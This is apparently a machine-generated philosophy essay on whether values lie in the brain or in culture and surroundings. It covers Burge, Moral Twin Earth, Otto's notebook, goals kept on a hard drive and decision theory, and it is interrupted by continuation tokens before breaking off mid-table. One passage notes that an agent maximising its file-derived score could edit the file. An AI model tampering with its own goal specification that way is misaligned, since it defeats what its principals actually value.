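Burge thought that many kinds of word could replace "arthritis" in his example, including "a social role term" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), such as "judge". Suppose that Ines, a new magistrate, wants above all to be a fair judge. She thinks that a fair judge hears both sides, takes no gifts, and telephones witnesses in the evening to clear up any doubts about them. An older colleague tells her that a fair judge never takes evidence without the parties' knowledge. Ines is mortified and says that she had got fairness wrong, rather than that she has her own idea of it.

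Ines could have a twin, with the same brain and the same history up to that conversation, in a country where lawyers expect judges to make private inquiries and call the judges who do so fair. By Burge's reasoning, Ines and her twin want different things when each wants to be "a fair judge". If each telephoned the witness, the twin would be doing what she wants, but Ines would not. If each cares about fairness for its own sake, their values differ even though their brains are the same.

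Contracts are a weaker example. A builder who takes pride in keeping his contracts signs one that requires "reasonable notice". He thinks a week is enough, but in his trade the phrase means a month. An identical builder in another town signs the same words, and there a week is enough. The two builders have to give different amounts of notice, but both value keeping their word, and an internalist can say that local custom determines only how they must do so.

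An internalist can say the same about Ines only if she and her twin share some fixed aim, as the builders share the aim of keeping their word. The obvious candidate, being what people in one's own community call fair, would make Ines only a conformist, embarrassed in the way a dinner guest is after picking up the wrong fork. Most people who want to be fair want more than to meet their community's definition of the word.

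### Who may correct whom

The internalists Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal reject Burge's last step. They argue that in both communities the patient has his own idea, which covers ailments in the thigh. Bach argues from the odd inferences the man draws, and Crane from his dispositions, which are the same in both communities. On this view, the man's belief about his thigh was true, and he just used the wrong word to express it. Burge admits that someone who half understands a word also has some thought that fits his own understanding of it.

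The best evidence against their reading is that the patient accepts the correction. If he had meant his own broader ailment, the doctor would have told him nothing about it, and he could have answered that they were using the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his willingness to let experts correct him, which philosophers call deference, as part of the reason his belief is about arthritis.

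The argument for culture depends on Ines deferring to her community about what "fair" means. Suppose she had instead told her colleague, "Call that fair if you like. I want to find out who is lying." It would then be natural to say that she had never wanted what he calls fairness, and that she would value the same thing in either country.

But a willingness to defer is itself in the brain. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* argues that speakers implicitly understand their language as a shared practice, one they can be mistaken about. Their own beliefs then justify tying what they mean to their community. Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, similarly holds that social usage can determine what a person means, even on a theory that starts from the best interpretation of that person's behaviour. If this is right, Ines's brain determines whose usage counts, and that usage determines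 what she wants. Her brain contains a pointer, as the commenter on Linsefors's essay thought. By the definition of internalism, that counts as externalism, unless the pointer is all there is to the value, in which case Ines is a conformist again.

The philosopher Michael McKinsey asks whether Burge's argument shows that what people believe depends on their social and linguistic environment. Suppose that Arthur, a medical expert, has a perfect grasp of arthritis but lives in a community that has no word for it. His beliefs about the disease can't depend on how others use the word. This is a problem for Burge's stronger claim, made in 1988, that nobody can think about arthritis without being related to others who are better placed to say what it is. But Burge's first patient is not an expert. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, Burge's arguments rely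 on the fact that people don't know everything about what they think about. Arthur knows nearly everything about arthritis. Someone who worked out a new standard of conduct before anyone had a name for it would be in Arthur's position, and culture would be at most a cause of that person's value.

### People who refuse correction

Moral reformers don't accept correction, and we admire some of them for it. Suppose the competent lawyers in a country agree that a trial can be fair when the law bars women from the jury, but one lawyer, Ruth, disagrees. If competent speakers settle what "fair" means, Ruth has misunderstood the word, yet hardly anyone would describe her that way. Even her opponents would try to refute her rather than explain the word to her.

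*Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* (Sawyer, 2003) sets out a second argument of Burge's that suits Ruth better. A man uses the word "sofa" correctly and knows what everybody thinks sofas are. He comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, not meant for sitting on, and he proposes sensible ways to find out. His duplicate lives where the things that look like sofas are works of art and would typically collapse under a person's weight. The first man has a false theory about sofas, while his duplicate has a true theory about something else. Both men understand their words, though neither accepts the common opinion.

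Sawyer explains that this is possible because competent speakers arrive at a definition by reflecting on clear examples, and those examples can show that the definition they agreed on was wrong. So someone can reject the definition and still be talking about the same thing as everyone else. Ruth might start with trials that she and the other lawyers all call fair, ask what made them fair, and argue against the others that the same reason rules out a jury without women.

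So an externalist can accept that reformers exist. But the sofa case gives less support to the claim that values are partly in culture, because the duplicates live among different objects, much as Putnam's twins live among different liquids. It is also much easier to test whether a sofa is for sitting on than whether a jury is fair. And some reformers give up the word. A person who says "if that's fair, then I don't care about fairness" has a value that doesn't depend on what "fair" means.

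Åsa Wikforss, whom Sawyer is answering, suggests another way to resist Burge. Experts can be wrong about a disease, so perhaps Burge's two communities have different theories of the same disease, and the patient means the same by "arthritis" in both. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulated that the first community is right to apply its word only to the joints, and that such cases surely occur. This is a good reply about a disease but a less convincing one about fairness, because many people would say that Ines's country and her twin's have different opinions about the same thing, and that at most one of them is right.

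### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built a thought experiment on that reaction to attack the theory that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of it, much as H2O regulates our use of "water". *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (Dowell, 2014) quotes their case at length. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" as we do, to judge actions, persons and institutions, but different natural properties regulate their use. Suppose, for example, that our word "right" tracks what makes people happiest, and theirs tracks what fulfils certain duties.

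Suppose a visitor from Earth hears someone there say that it is right to keep a promise that will make everyone miserable, and says that it isn't. Horgan and Timmons think it is natural to say that the two disagree. When Putnam's visitors found XYZ in the lakes, it was natural to say that the two planets meant different things by "water" and so did not disagree. If "right" worked like "water", we should react to both cases in the same way. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the properties regulating a community's use of "right" don't fix what the word means.

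The same reasoning counts against any externalist view on which local usage determines what Ines wants when she wants to be fair. On such a view, if Ines says that fair judges never telephone witnesses and her twin says they may, both are right, each about her own kind of fairness. But they seem to be arguing about the same thing. The objection also applies beyond theories about causes. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, describes it as a threat to any view on which natural facts settle the moral facts.

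It doesn't follow that internalism is true. People on the two planets apply "right" to different things, so their brains differ as well as their surroundings. The example therefore can't decide between the two views. Internalists may also face the same objection. If each person's own dispositions determined what they meant by "right", two people with different dispositions would be talking past each other too.

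Philosophers have defended the causal theory in several ways. Some say that Horgan and Timmons left out important details, and others say that ordinary people don't react the way Horgan and Timmons report. A third group, including David Copp and Mark van Roojen, accepts the reaction and argues that their kind of theory can allow for it. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word, because they may be arguing about what it should mean.

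Dowell argues that the reaction should carry no weight as evidence about meaning, even if everybody has it. When we refuse to call XYZ "water", we are using our own word, and knowing how to use a word might include knowing something about what it applies to. But when we say that the people of Moral Twin Earth mean the same as we do by "right", we are making a claim about an imaginary language, and knowing English doesn't make us good at judging such claims. Dowell points out that the average child has learned about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many from a single encounter, and that children learn moral words early. It would be surprising if a small child who could say "that's not right" also had the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

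Dowell also offers defenders of the causal theory an alternative account of meaning from Ruth Millikan, in which a word's reference depends on what has kept people using it. Millikan's simplest example is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail. Most splashes are false alarms, but the splash still means danger, because other beavers gain from taking cover only when there is danger. Speakers needn't know what has kept their words in use, so they could feel that they disagreed with the people of Moral Twin Earth when they did not.

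This reply is strong as an account of what "right" means, but it helps less in explaining what someone values. Suppose that Ines met her twin, learned that "fair" meant something else in the twin's country, and still tried to talk her out of telephoning witnesses. This would show that Ines cares about something the local use of "fair" doesn't settle, whatever we conclude about the word. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related point about a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is right by both communities' standards. The visitor still has to choose which standard to consult, and knowing how each community uses its words doesn't determine that choice.

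The case also shows two ways of accepting correction. Ines may trust her colleague to know more than she does about fairness, as she might trust a guide to know the mountains. Her colleague's opinion then doesn't determine what is fair, just as the guide's opinion doesn't determine where the mountains are. The builder accepts that "reasonable notice" means a month because people in his trade use the phrase that way, and their usage determines what it means. Only the builder's kind of deference lets a community determine content. His identical counterpart in the other town doesn't disagree with him morally about notice periods. The argument for culture should therefore work best for values that belong to a practice, where the participants make the rules.

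### Sportsmanship, honour and a fast

Philosophers call "good" and "right" thin concepts because they evaluate something but barely describe it. Thick concepts, such as courage or sportsmanship, both describe and evaluate. Some thick concepts apply only within a practice. In football, a team will often kick the ball out of play when an opponent is hurt, and the other side then throws it back to them. A player who cares about sportsmanship wants to give the ball back. In a world without football, throwing a ball to eleven strangers wouldn't be the same courtesy.

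*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking of preferences leaves this out. The ranking can record that the player would rather return the ball than keep it, but not that returning it shows respect. The paper's examples are applauding a performance and bowing in greeting, where following the rule is itself the expression of appreciation or respect. People who model choice by preferences alone tend either to add a reward for following the rule or to explain the respect by the benefits it brings. Neither approach describes what the player thinks he is doing. The paper adds that people often decide by asking what is appropriate to their role, as Ines does.

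This is a good argument against treating a value as a ranking, but an internalist need not treat it as one. The player knows what returning the ball means to the other side, and a complete record of his brain would include that knowledge along with his preferences. Suppose all the other teams agreed last night to drop the custom and he hasn't heard. If he throws the ball back tomorrow, he will only puzzle people. But he still wants to be courteous to his opponents, so only the way to do it has changed.

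A value can even outlast the practice it belongs to. Don Quixote wants to live as a knight-errant when there are no knights-errant left, and his neighbours' indifference doesn't weaken the wish. He learned chivalry from books and means to follow their rules, even if, as an internalist can say, he now carries it around in his head. If he found that he had misremembered a rule, he would correct himself by the books.

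Honour depends more heavily on other people. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where a man may bet a substantial part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is plainly outmatched. The bet makes no financial sense, but the man is standing by his allies and saving face. The paper also discusses Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. Mauss found that people must reciprocate a gift, but only after a delay, because reciprocating at once would turn it into a transaction. Whether a man has saved face or reciprocated a gift properly depends on what others in his society recognise.

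Schmer-Galunder also argues that for many peoples identity is tied to a place, and that values are "encoded in that place via obligations, memories and kinship", so no other territory could replace it. But memories are in people's brains. And no other territory will do because the value is about that particular place, just as Maya wouldn't accept a replacement for her father. Obligations and kinship are more plausible examples of things outside the head that help determine a value. Suppose a man living in a city wants to look after his mother's family's land, and thinks this means keeping strangers out. Among his kin it means burning off the undergrowth every year. If he would let an elder correct him, and if what the elders count as looking after the land settles what it is, he is in the position of Burge's patient. Even then, his value need not be located in the land, just as sunburn is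 caused by the sun but located in the skin.

The internalist's general answer is that people who belong to a practice have it in their heads. This is convincing for experienced members. A Balinese man who has bet on cockfights all his life doesn't have to ask anyone which bird to back. If he knows everything that honour requires of him, he is like Arthur, the expert on arthritis, and nothing is left for his community's usage to determine.

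The answer is much less convincing about people who know only part of a practice, and in a large practice that is nearly everyone. A Muslim woman may want to keep the Ramadan fast properly without knowing whether using an inhaler would break it. She asks a scholar, who consults earlier rulings. What she wants includes something she doesn't know, and the scholar may not know it either until he checks. But she would probably say that the scholars are telling her what God requires and that they could be mistaken. She defers to them as Ines might defer to a better-informed colleague, so their usage doesn't determine what she values.

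The builder can't say this about his contract, because there is no further fact that the custom of the trade could get wrong. Suppose he values being a good member of his guild, and by that he means doing whatever the guild's rules require. He knows some of the rules and relies on the officers for the rest. If the officers know all of them, the complete content of his value is in people's brains, though only part of it is in his, so a collective internalist can accept this case. But the officers may have forgotten some of the rules and have to look them up in the rule book when a member asks.

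## A goal kept in a notebook or on a hard drive

A guild's rule book could matter to a member's values in two ways. It might store part of what he values, much as his brain stores the rules he remembers. Or, if he aims to do whatever the guild requires, it might determine what he is aiming at without storing any of his values. Philosophers have argued about the first possibility mainly through the story of a man with a notebook. The commenter who replied to Linsefors in 2022 used the example of a hard drive to make the second point.

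### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

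"The Extended Mind" relies on what philosophers call the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, we should count it as part of the thinking. The principle applies to healthy people too. Players of the video game Tetris can turn a falling block by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds, or imagine it turned, which takes about 1,000. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether the block will fit. If a brain implant turned the blocks, we would readily call that part of the player's thinking, so by the parity principle, pressing the button counts too.

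Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting an object as part of the mind, and Otto's notebook meets them. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition is necessary, since people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing.

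They also gave Otto a twin who is identical to him from the skin inward but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. They hold that Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street. If values can be outside the head in the same way, internalism about values is false, whatever one thinks about the meanings of words.

### A vow on a page

Clark and Chalmers's example was an address, which is not a value, and they said almost nothing about desires. They did suggest that a waiter might keep track of a regular customer's favourite meals, and that one could perhaps call this an extended desire.

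Suppose Otto gave up meat years ago because he thought it wrong to kill animals for a meal, and wrote a vow in his notebook. He has since forgotten the vow. Before eating, he checks the page, agrees with it every time, and turns down the lamb. Twin Otto once thought it wrong to refuse what someone had cooked for him, so his notebook has a vow to eat whatever a host serves. He agrees with his page too, and eats the lamb. If Otto's vow were in his memory, we would say he valued the lives of animals even while he was thinking about something else. By the parity principle, we should say the same when the vow is in his notebook.

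The argument is weaker for vows than for addresses. A person who needs an address knows that he needs it and looks it up, but part of having a value is noticing when it applies. A man who cares about animals winces at a joke about slaughterhouses and hesitates over a leather coat, while Otto does neither until he happens to open the notebook. Otto must also already want to keep his vows, or reading them would have no effect on him. The notebook therefore serves only some of the functions of a value. Values stored in brains don't always serve all of them either, since plenty of sincere people forget their principles when they should apply them.

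### Using a thing without including it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that Clark's reasoning would imply that a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is concluding that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. The neurons that make a muscle contract are closely coupled to it, but they are not part of the muscle. Likewise, Otto may depend on the page in his notebook without the page being part of what he values.

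Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, replies that the argument gets from coupling to constitution through the parity principle, which concerns the job a thing does. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher agree that the main argument doesn't commit the fallacy, but in *Cognitive Spread* they say that a mind spreads over a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. Otto's vow probably does better on that test if he can defend it to a puzzled host than if he can only hold up the page.

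Adams and Aizawa also argue that thinking has to involve contents that don't derive from anyone's conventions. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people use them in a certain way. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but it can't assign a meaning to the firing of some set of neurons this way, because nobody can pick out the neurons. Chalmers answers that memories stored in the brain also derive their content from something else, their relations to conscious states.

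Clark objected that people can think in pictures whose meaning is set by convention, such as the overlapping circles that stand for sets. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention is only a historical condition of such thoughts, just as cars had to exist before anyone could picture one. An internalist can likewise call the invention of sportsmanship a historical condition of valuing it, at least for players who know the custom well enough not to need correcting.

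According to *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017), Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could logically extend beyond the brain but deny that this happens. That is a reasonable position in psychology, but internalism about values excludes even possible cases.

Clark imagines a woman, Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head that exchanges signals directly with her neurons. Chalmers observes that even determined opponents of the extended mind accept that the circuit is part of Diva's thinking. If a similar circuit held one of her values, that value would be outside her biological brain. An internalist could fairly respond that the circuit is a replacement part for the brain and belongs in B.

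Otto has to look at his notebook to use it, so it isn't a spare part in that sense. Chalmers considers this the best objection to the extended mind. The mind may be whatever lies between perception and action, which would exclude anything a person must perceive to use. He doesn't find the objection decisive, because a notebook entry can explain what Otto does in much the same way as a memory would.

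*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) argues for a more conservative explanation, in which the mind depends heavily on its surroundings and uses them without including them. Someone who wants to speak to the only other person in a room doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because he can look for the one thing that moves. The room saves him some thinking, but we gain nothing by calling it part of his mind. Rupert also discusses old people who manage at home but not in an institution, because things around the house remind them what to do next. Daniel Dennett said that moving them out separates them from large parts of their minds. Rupert thinks it is enough to say that they have lost their reminders. If Maya is wondering whether to move her father out of his home, either description gives her the same reason to hesitate.

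Rupert's argument also applies to culture. To understand why Germany invaded Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, we couldn't understand Maya's values without knowing about her parish, but that doesn't make the parish part of her values.

### If only present thoughts are mental

Brie Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook has the same status as his stored memories, and concludes that neither is strictly part of his mind. In *The Narrow Mind*, she counts only occurrent states as mental in the full sense, meaning thoughts, desires and sensations a person is currently having. Standing states, such as Inga's belief about the museum while she is thinking of lunch, are mental only in a derivative sense, because they can become occurrent or affect occurrent states.

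Clark and Chalmers claimed that their example had an advantage over Putnam's, because his twins behave identically whichever liquid is in the lakes, whereas the two Ottos walk to different streets. Gertler replies that the Ottos do so only because they have different thoughts after reading their notebooks. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. The Ottos' brains therefore already differ by the time they walk to different streets. The brains of the two men with the vows also differ at the table, because one man is thinking about animals and the other about his host.

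Gertler also describes Elsa, whose thoughts are controlled by a demon. The demon is always available, Elsa can't help accepting the thoughts he gives her, and she once allowed him to do as he liked, so he meets all the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. He would then be part of Elsa's mind. But if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside her mind, and the demon is just such a thing.

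These are good reasons for doubting that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, but Gertler's own view doesn't help people who think that values are stored in the brain. Maya's devotion to her father is a standing state for most of the day. On Gertler's view, it is no more strictly mental while she does her taxes or sleeps than the vow in Otto's notebook. It is better to accept that values are mostly standing states, and so not strictly mental in Gertler's sense, because otherwise we would have to say that Maya values her father's comfort only while she is thinking about it. In that case, showing that a notebook is outside the mind doesn't show that it can't hold a value.

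Gertler compares a person's passing thoughts to cars from one factory. The cars belong together because the same factory made them, though the factory isn't one of the cars. Likewise, the thoughts belong together because one lasting body produces them. We appeal to people's values to explain years of conduct, so values seem to belong with the lasting body rather than with the passing thoughts.

### A fictional place and a wider system

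It may be a mistake to look for values in any place. The philosopher Adam Toon argues that the mind is "a useful fiction". According to Gough (2025) in *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, Toon thinks we ordinarily talk as if people had a private inner world that contains their beliefs and desires. He thinks this talk is indispensable but that we shouldn't take it literally.

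Gough agrees that there is no such inner world but denies that people have to talk as if there were. In the *Iliad* a warrior has feelings, urges and second thoughts but no single inner place that holds them, and his hands and feet can also be eager to fight. Gough finds that talk of beliefs and desires is far older and more widespread than the idea of an inner space containing them.

If Toon is right, Maya's devotion is no more literally inside her than Otto's vow is inside his notebook. There would then be much less reason to argue about where values are stored. But internalism as a claim about V(B,E) would survive, because that claim doesn't mention a place. We could still ask whether it could be right to describe one person as caring about animals and wrong to describe another that way, even if their brains were the same.

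In *Like-Minded*, Andrew Sneddon (2011) notes that philosophers have long argued over whether morality rests on reason, as Kant thought, or on the passions, as Hume did, and that both sides look for its foundations inside individuals. His Wide Moral Systems Hypothesis is that those foundations centrally include capacities for taking part in cognitive systems that extend beyond the individual. The hypothesis covers moral judgment and reasoning, holding people responsible, and acting. For example, if Maya and her brother can work out what they owe their father only by talking it over, the conversation might be part of their moral reasoning rather than a source of information for it.

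Sneddon distinguishes shallow from deep externalism. A shallow externalist starts with something we already attribute to a person, such as a belief, and argues that it depends on surroundings. A deep externalist starts with the joint system and attributes to each person only what they need to take part in it. On the deep view, Maya wouldn't need to have all of the family's reasoning in her head. Her contribution could be entirely inside her and still depend on the system for being what it is, just as being a predator is a property of a single animal, but one it has only because there is prey.

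Sneddon treats the hypothesis as empirical. Even if it is true, a value's content could be fixed inside the head, and Sneddon says the book is not about that content. Someone who scanned only Maya's brain might find everything she cares about but miss much of how she reaches a moral judgment.

### A name in the brain, a goal on the drive

The hard drive is a simpler example than the notebook because nobody needs to claim that the drive is part of anyone's mind. The 2022 commenter imagined a person whose goal was stored on an external hard drive and whose brain contained only the drive's name, as a pointer to the goal. Someone who examined only the brain could not recover the goal.

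Suppose that before his illness Otto typed out what he most wanted to protect and saved the file on a drive labelled K7. He has forgotten what he typed. He knows only that his goal is in the file on K7, and he hasn't reread it. Let E be his surroundings, including the drive, and let u be the utility function that scores outcomes by his goal. His brain contains a method, t, for getting from the surroundings to a utility function: find K7, open the file and use the rule in it. So

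u = t(E).

Otto's brain is enough to determine t, but u also depends on the drive. Suppose two worlds differ only in the contents of Otto's file, which is about the oaks behind his house in world A and the herons on the river in world B. Each world has 40 oaks, 6 herons and one hard drive.

| How we score a world | Score of world A | Score of world B |
|---|---|---|
| t(A), Otto's goal if he lives in A: count the oaks | 40 | 40 |
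| t(B), Otto's goal if he lives in B: count the herons | 6 | 6 |
| t(E)(E): score each world by the file found in it | 40 | 6 |
| A goal of having hard drives: count the drives | 1 | 1 |

Otto's goal is stored on a hard drive, but it has nothing to do with hard drives. A man who wanted to own hard drives, by contrast, could have that entire goal in his brain, and we could learn from his brain alone that he valued them.

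The expression t(E)(E) is easy to confuse with t(E). But t(E) is a utility function, while t(E)(E) is the score that this function gives to the world where the file is. In the table, t(E)(E) gives A 40 and B only 6, though the same trees and birds are in both. Anyone who tried to maximise it could start in B and raise the score to 40 by editing the file. Otto's goal in B is to have herons, and editing a file doesn't produce any. (The entries for t(E)(E) lie on a diagonal, like the ones for the desire that Oscar and Twin Oscar share.)

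### Is the goal just to follow the file?

An internalist will say that Otto values doing what is in the file on K7 in both worlds, and that this value is entirely in his brain. On this view, the oaks and the herons are only what the value requires of him in one world or the other, just as keeping his word may require a builder to give a week's notice in one town but not in another.

Clark and Chalmers considered a similar suggestion, that Otto believes only that the museum is at whatever address is in his notebook. They replied that this adds one step too many, since nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by her beliefs about her own memory. Nor would anyone say that Maya's real value is to do whatever is in her memory. This reply works for a notebook that Otto uses all day. It works badly for K7, because the unread file doesn't guide anything he does. If he is hunting through drawers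 for the drive, "he wants to do what is in the file" describes his behaviour well.

But the file may not describe what Otto cares about for its own sake. A library user who has only a call number wants the particular book it refers to. If a librarian puts a different book at that number, the user still wants the original. A soldier who prides himself on obedience is as content with new orders as with the old ones. Whether Otto resembles the library user or the soldier depends on how he would react if he learned that someone had changed the file.

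His reaction to reading the unaltered file matters too, and the internalist is right in two possible cases. He might say "Of course, the wood!" when a page about herons would have baffled him. In that case his brain had probably kept the goal in a form he couldn't reach, and a good enough scan might have found it. Or he might feel nothing about oaks and look after them only because he had resolved to follow the file. Then the value is loyalty to his own resolution, which was in his brain all along.

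The externalist needs Otto to react differently. His brain didn't favour oaks, since he would have accepted herons just as readily. But once he has read about the oaks, he cares about them and not about the file, and he thinks he has found out what he had been trying to protect. If he had let a neighbour fell some of the trees last month, he would feel he had failed at something that already mattered to him. An internalist can insist that the oaks became his goal only when he read the file and his brain changed. That explains what he does afterwards, but it is less satisfactory as advice to a friend who knows what is in the file and sees loggers arriving before Otto has read it. If she wants to do right by him, she has reason to try to stop them in world A but not in world B.

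### The vandal

Suppose a vandal overwrites the file with an instruction to burn down the wood. If Otto's pointer refers to whatever the file on K7 currently contains, his goal is now to burn down the wood. If it refers to what he originally typed, his goal is still to protect the oaks, and the file is now misleading evidence of that goal.

Gertler describes a similar trick, in which someone secretly replaces the notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the museum's address as 51st Street. Gertler says that if Otto consults the copy to find out what he believes, he gets the wrong answer, because the copy hasn't been in his life long enough and he never endorsed what is in it. The same seems true of the vow. If a prankster changed the page and Otto ate the lamb, he would have broken his vow without knowing it. This suggests that the original text matters more than the current text. The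 case is less clear if the false page stays in the notebook for ten years and Otto agrees with it before every meal. Without a condition of past endorsement, what the page says would presumably have become his own.

Whether Otto's pointer is to the present text or the original is a fact about Otto, because it depends on what he meant when he put his trust in K7 and on what he would say about the vandal. An internalist can add that it therefore depends on his brain. But we can't learn from either kind of pointer that the goal is about oaks. If the pointer is to the original text, the surroundings that matter are in the past, just as a red patch is sunburn because of a past event, exposure to the sun.

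Suppose the vandal wipes the drive in both worlds and no copy survives. The two Ottos then have matching brains and matching blank drives, and nobody will ever find out which of them was after the oaks. An externalist who thinks a goal can point to a past text must say that their goals still differ. This is uncomfortable but not absurd, because there is still a fact about who the heirs in a lost will were, even though a court can't carry it out.

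### Does culture meet Otto's conditions?

Some of culture is as available as Otto's notebook. Maya can't get through a day without her language or her neighbours' expectations. But most people rarely consult the statutes, scriptures and rulings that might bear on what they do, and they don't accept everything they find there. Ruth argues with the other lawyers about juries. Someone who grew up with both a church and a trade union may have to choose between what they taught him, whereas Otto never has to choose between two notebooks.

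Past endorsement is the condition that culture is furthest from meeting, because nobody has consciously accepted more than a tiny part of their culture. Rupert shows that without this condition, Otto would already believe the correct phone number of every stranger in the directory, which is absurd, since anyone with a telephone can call directory assistance, get an answer easily and believe it at once. But if we keep the condition, Rupert argues, conscious acceptance inside the head has a special authority, and it becomes more natural to say that the mind uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of the mind. Chalmers is willing to use the condition to remove some of the surplus beliefs and to accept any that remain as a surprising result.

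It would be harder to accept that a notebook gives its owner extra values than that it gives them extra beliefs about telephone numbers. Sneddon discusses Mark Sprevak's argument that the reasoning behind the extended mind, applied consistently, implies that anyone who buys a book believes everything in it. Sneddon resists the argument, but allows that a book on a familiar subject, in a language its owner reads, might hold something like beliefs for an owner who would accept them on reading. That is just about tolerable for a history book, but it would be very strange to say that a man came to value chastity when a book of monastic rules he had ordered was delivered.

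A novice who joins a monastery commits herself to its rule, which is more than buying a copy. Suppose she vows to live by all of it after reading only half. Her vow resembles the free hand that Elsa gave the demon. It doesn't put the unread chapters into her mind, but they can still determine what she has vowed to do. If one of them forbids nuns to own a pen, she is breaking her vow by keeping hers.

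Clark and Chalmers noticed the same difference in Burge's arthritis case. If a patient relied on his doctor as Otto relies on his notebook, he would share the doctor's true belief that the pain in his thigh isn't arthritis. Burge's patient falsely believes that it is, because other people determine what his word means but don't remember things for him. Culture is therefore less like an extra memory in which people store their values than like the file on K7. Even then, few people have vowed to follow their whole culture. They point to parts of it, such as a monastic rule or the customs of a trade, and the novice has to decide what to do about her pen before she has read the chapter that covers it.

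## An agent that must learn its goals from the world

A novice who has vowed to live by a rule she hasn't finished reading is unsure what her own goal requires. Standard decision theory has no place for that kind of doubt. In its usual form, an agent has beliefs, which give each possible state of the world s a probability p(s), and a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number. The agent takes the act a with the highest expected utility,

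EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(x),

where x is the outcome of act a in state s, and the sum runs over all the states. Evidence changes p but leaves u alone. The novice can be unsure whether anyone will notice her pen, but not how to score being caught with it.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that the best arguments for maximising expected utility depend on the assumption of stable values that a single utility function can represent. People, machines and institutions often lack such values, partly because they are uncertain about what they value.

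The formula partly supports the 2022 commenter's complaint about decision theorists, because u doesn't vary with s. But a theorist who writes down u needn't have any view about where it came from or what determines it. An economist could copy Otto's goal from his hard drive, call it u and use the same formula.

### What economists mean by a preference

Economists disagree about what a utility function describes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, illustrate the two main views with the example of a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. We say he prefers coffee and believes the café has some. For a behaviourist, that description is only a convenient way to summarise a pattern in his behaviour. For a mentalist, his preference is as real as an electron, though nobody can observe it directly.

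Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended behaviourism in 2008, arguing that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. The reply is convincing, and it matters here because a behaviourist would have to say that Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same preferences, since the two would make the same choice between any two glasses.

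Mentalism differs from internalism, though, because a preference could be a real mental state even if its content depended on the lakes. Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain, and reject the more radical neuroeconomists' attempt to explain economic behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states.

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn proposed another reading in 1994. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they argued that theorists can often impute preferences to people from their social position, without asking what goes on in their heads. A firm in a competitive market acts as if it were maximising profit, whatever its managers believe and want, and would still do so if they were all replaced. Similarly, peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk. Satz and Ferejohn thought the method worked best under scarcity, when people have little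 choice. *Historical and Rational Choice Institutionalism* distinguishes imputing preferences this way from explaining them as caused by history or induced by people's strategic circumstances.

The preference stays with the position when the people change, but this supports externalism less than it seems to. A baker might maximise profit to avoid bankruptcy but care about keeping her father's recipes in use. We can predict what she will do from her position, but learn very little about what she values. Satz and Ferejohn don't deny that she has her own beliefs and desires. They show that an economist can explain a lot without them, but not that two bakers with identical brains could have different values.

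### One function for every possible file

Otto's goal was u = t(E), where t is his method for finding a goal in his surroundings E. A decision theorist can make this look like the standard case by scoring a pair of things, the surroundings and the outcome, instead of the outcome alone:

W(E,x) = t(E)(x).

W counts the oaks in x if the file is about oaks and the herons if it is about herons, but W itself never changes. An agent that hasn't read the file can average over its possible contents, as it would with any other unknown fact about the world.

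The trouble is that a utility function has no natural unit or zero. Choices reveal it only up to a change of scale, much as a thermometer can be marked in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we double every score, or add seven to each, we have the same goal with different numbers. So the fixed function is really

W(E,x) = k(E) t(E)(x) + c(E),

and someone has to choose a positive number k and a constant c for every file that Otto might find. His method t doesn't supply them.

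Suppose a gardening robot has its goal in a sealed file that it can't open until spring, but it must plant one kind of tree now. The goal is equally likely to be apples or pears. Planting apples scores 10 if the goal is apples, and planting pears scores 6 if the goal is pears. The wrong tree scores nothing.

| | Goal is apples | Goal is pears | Expected score | Expected score if we double the pear scale |
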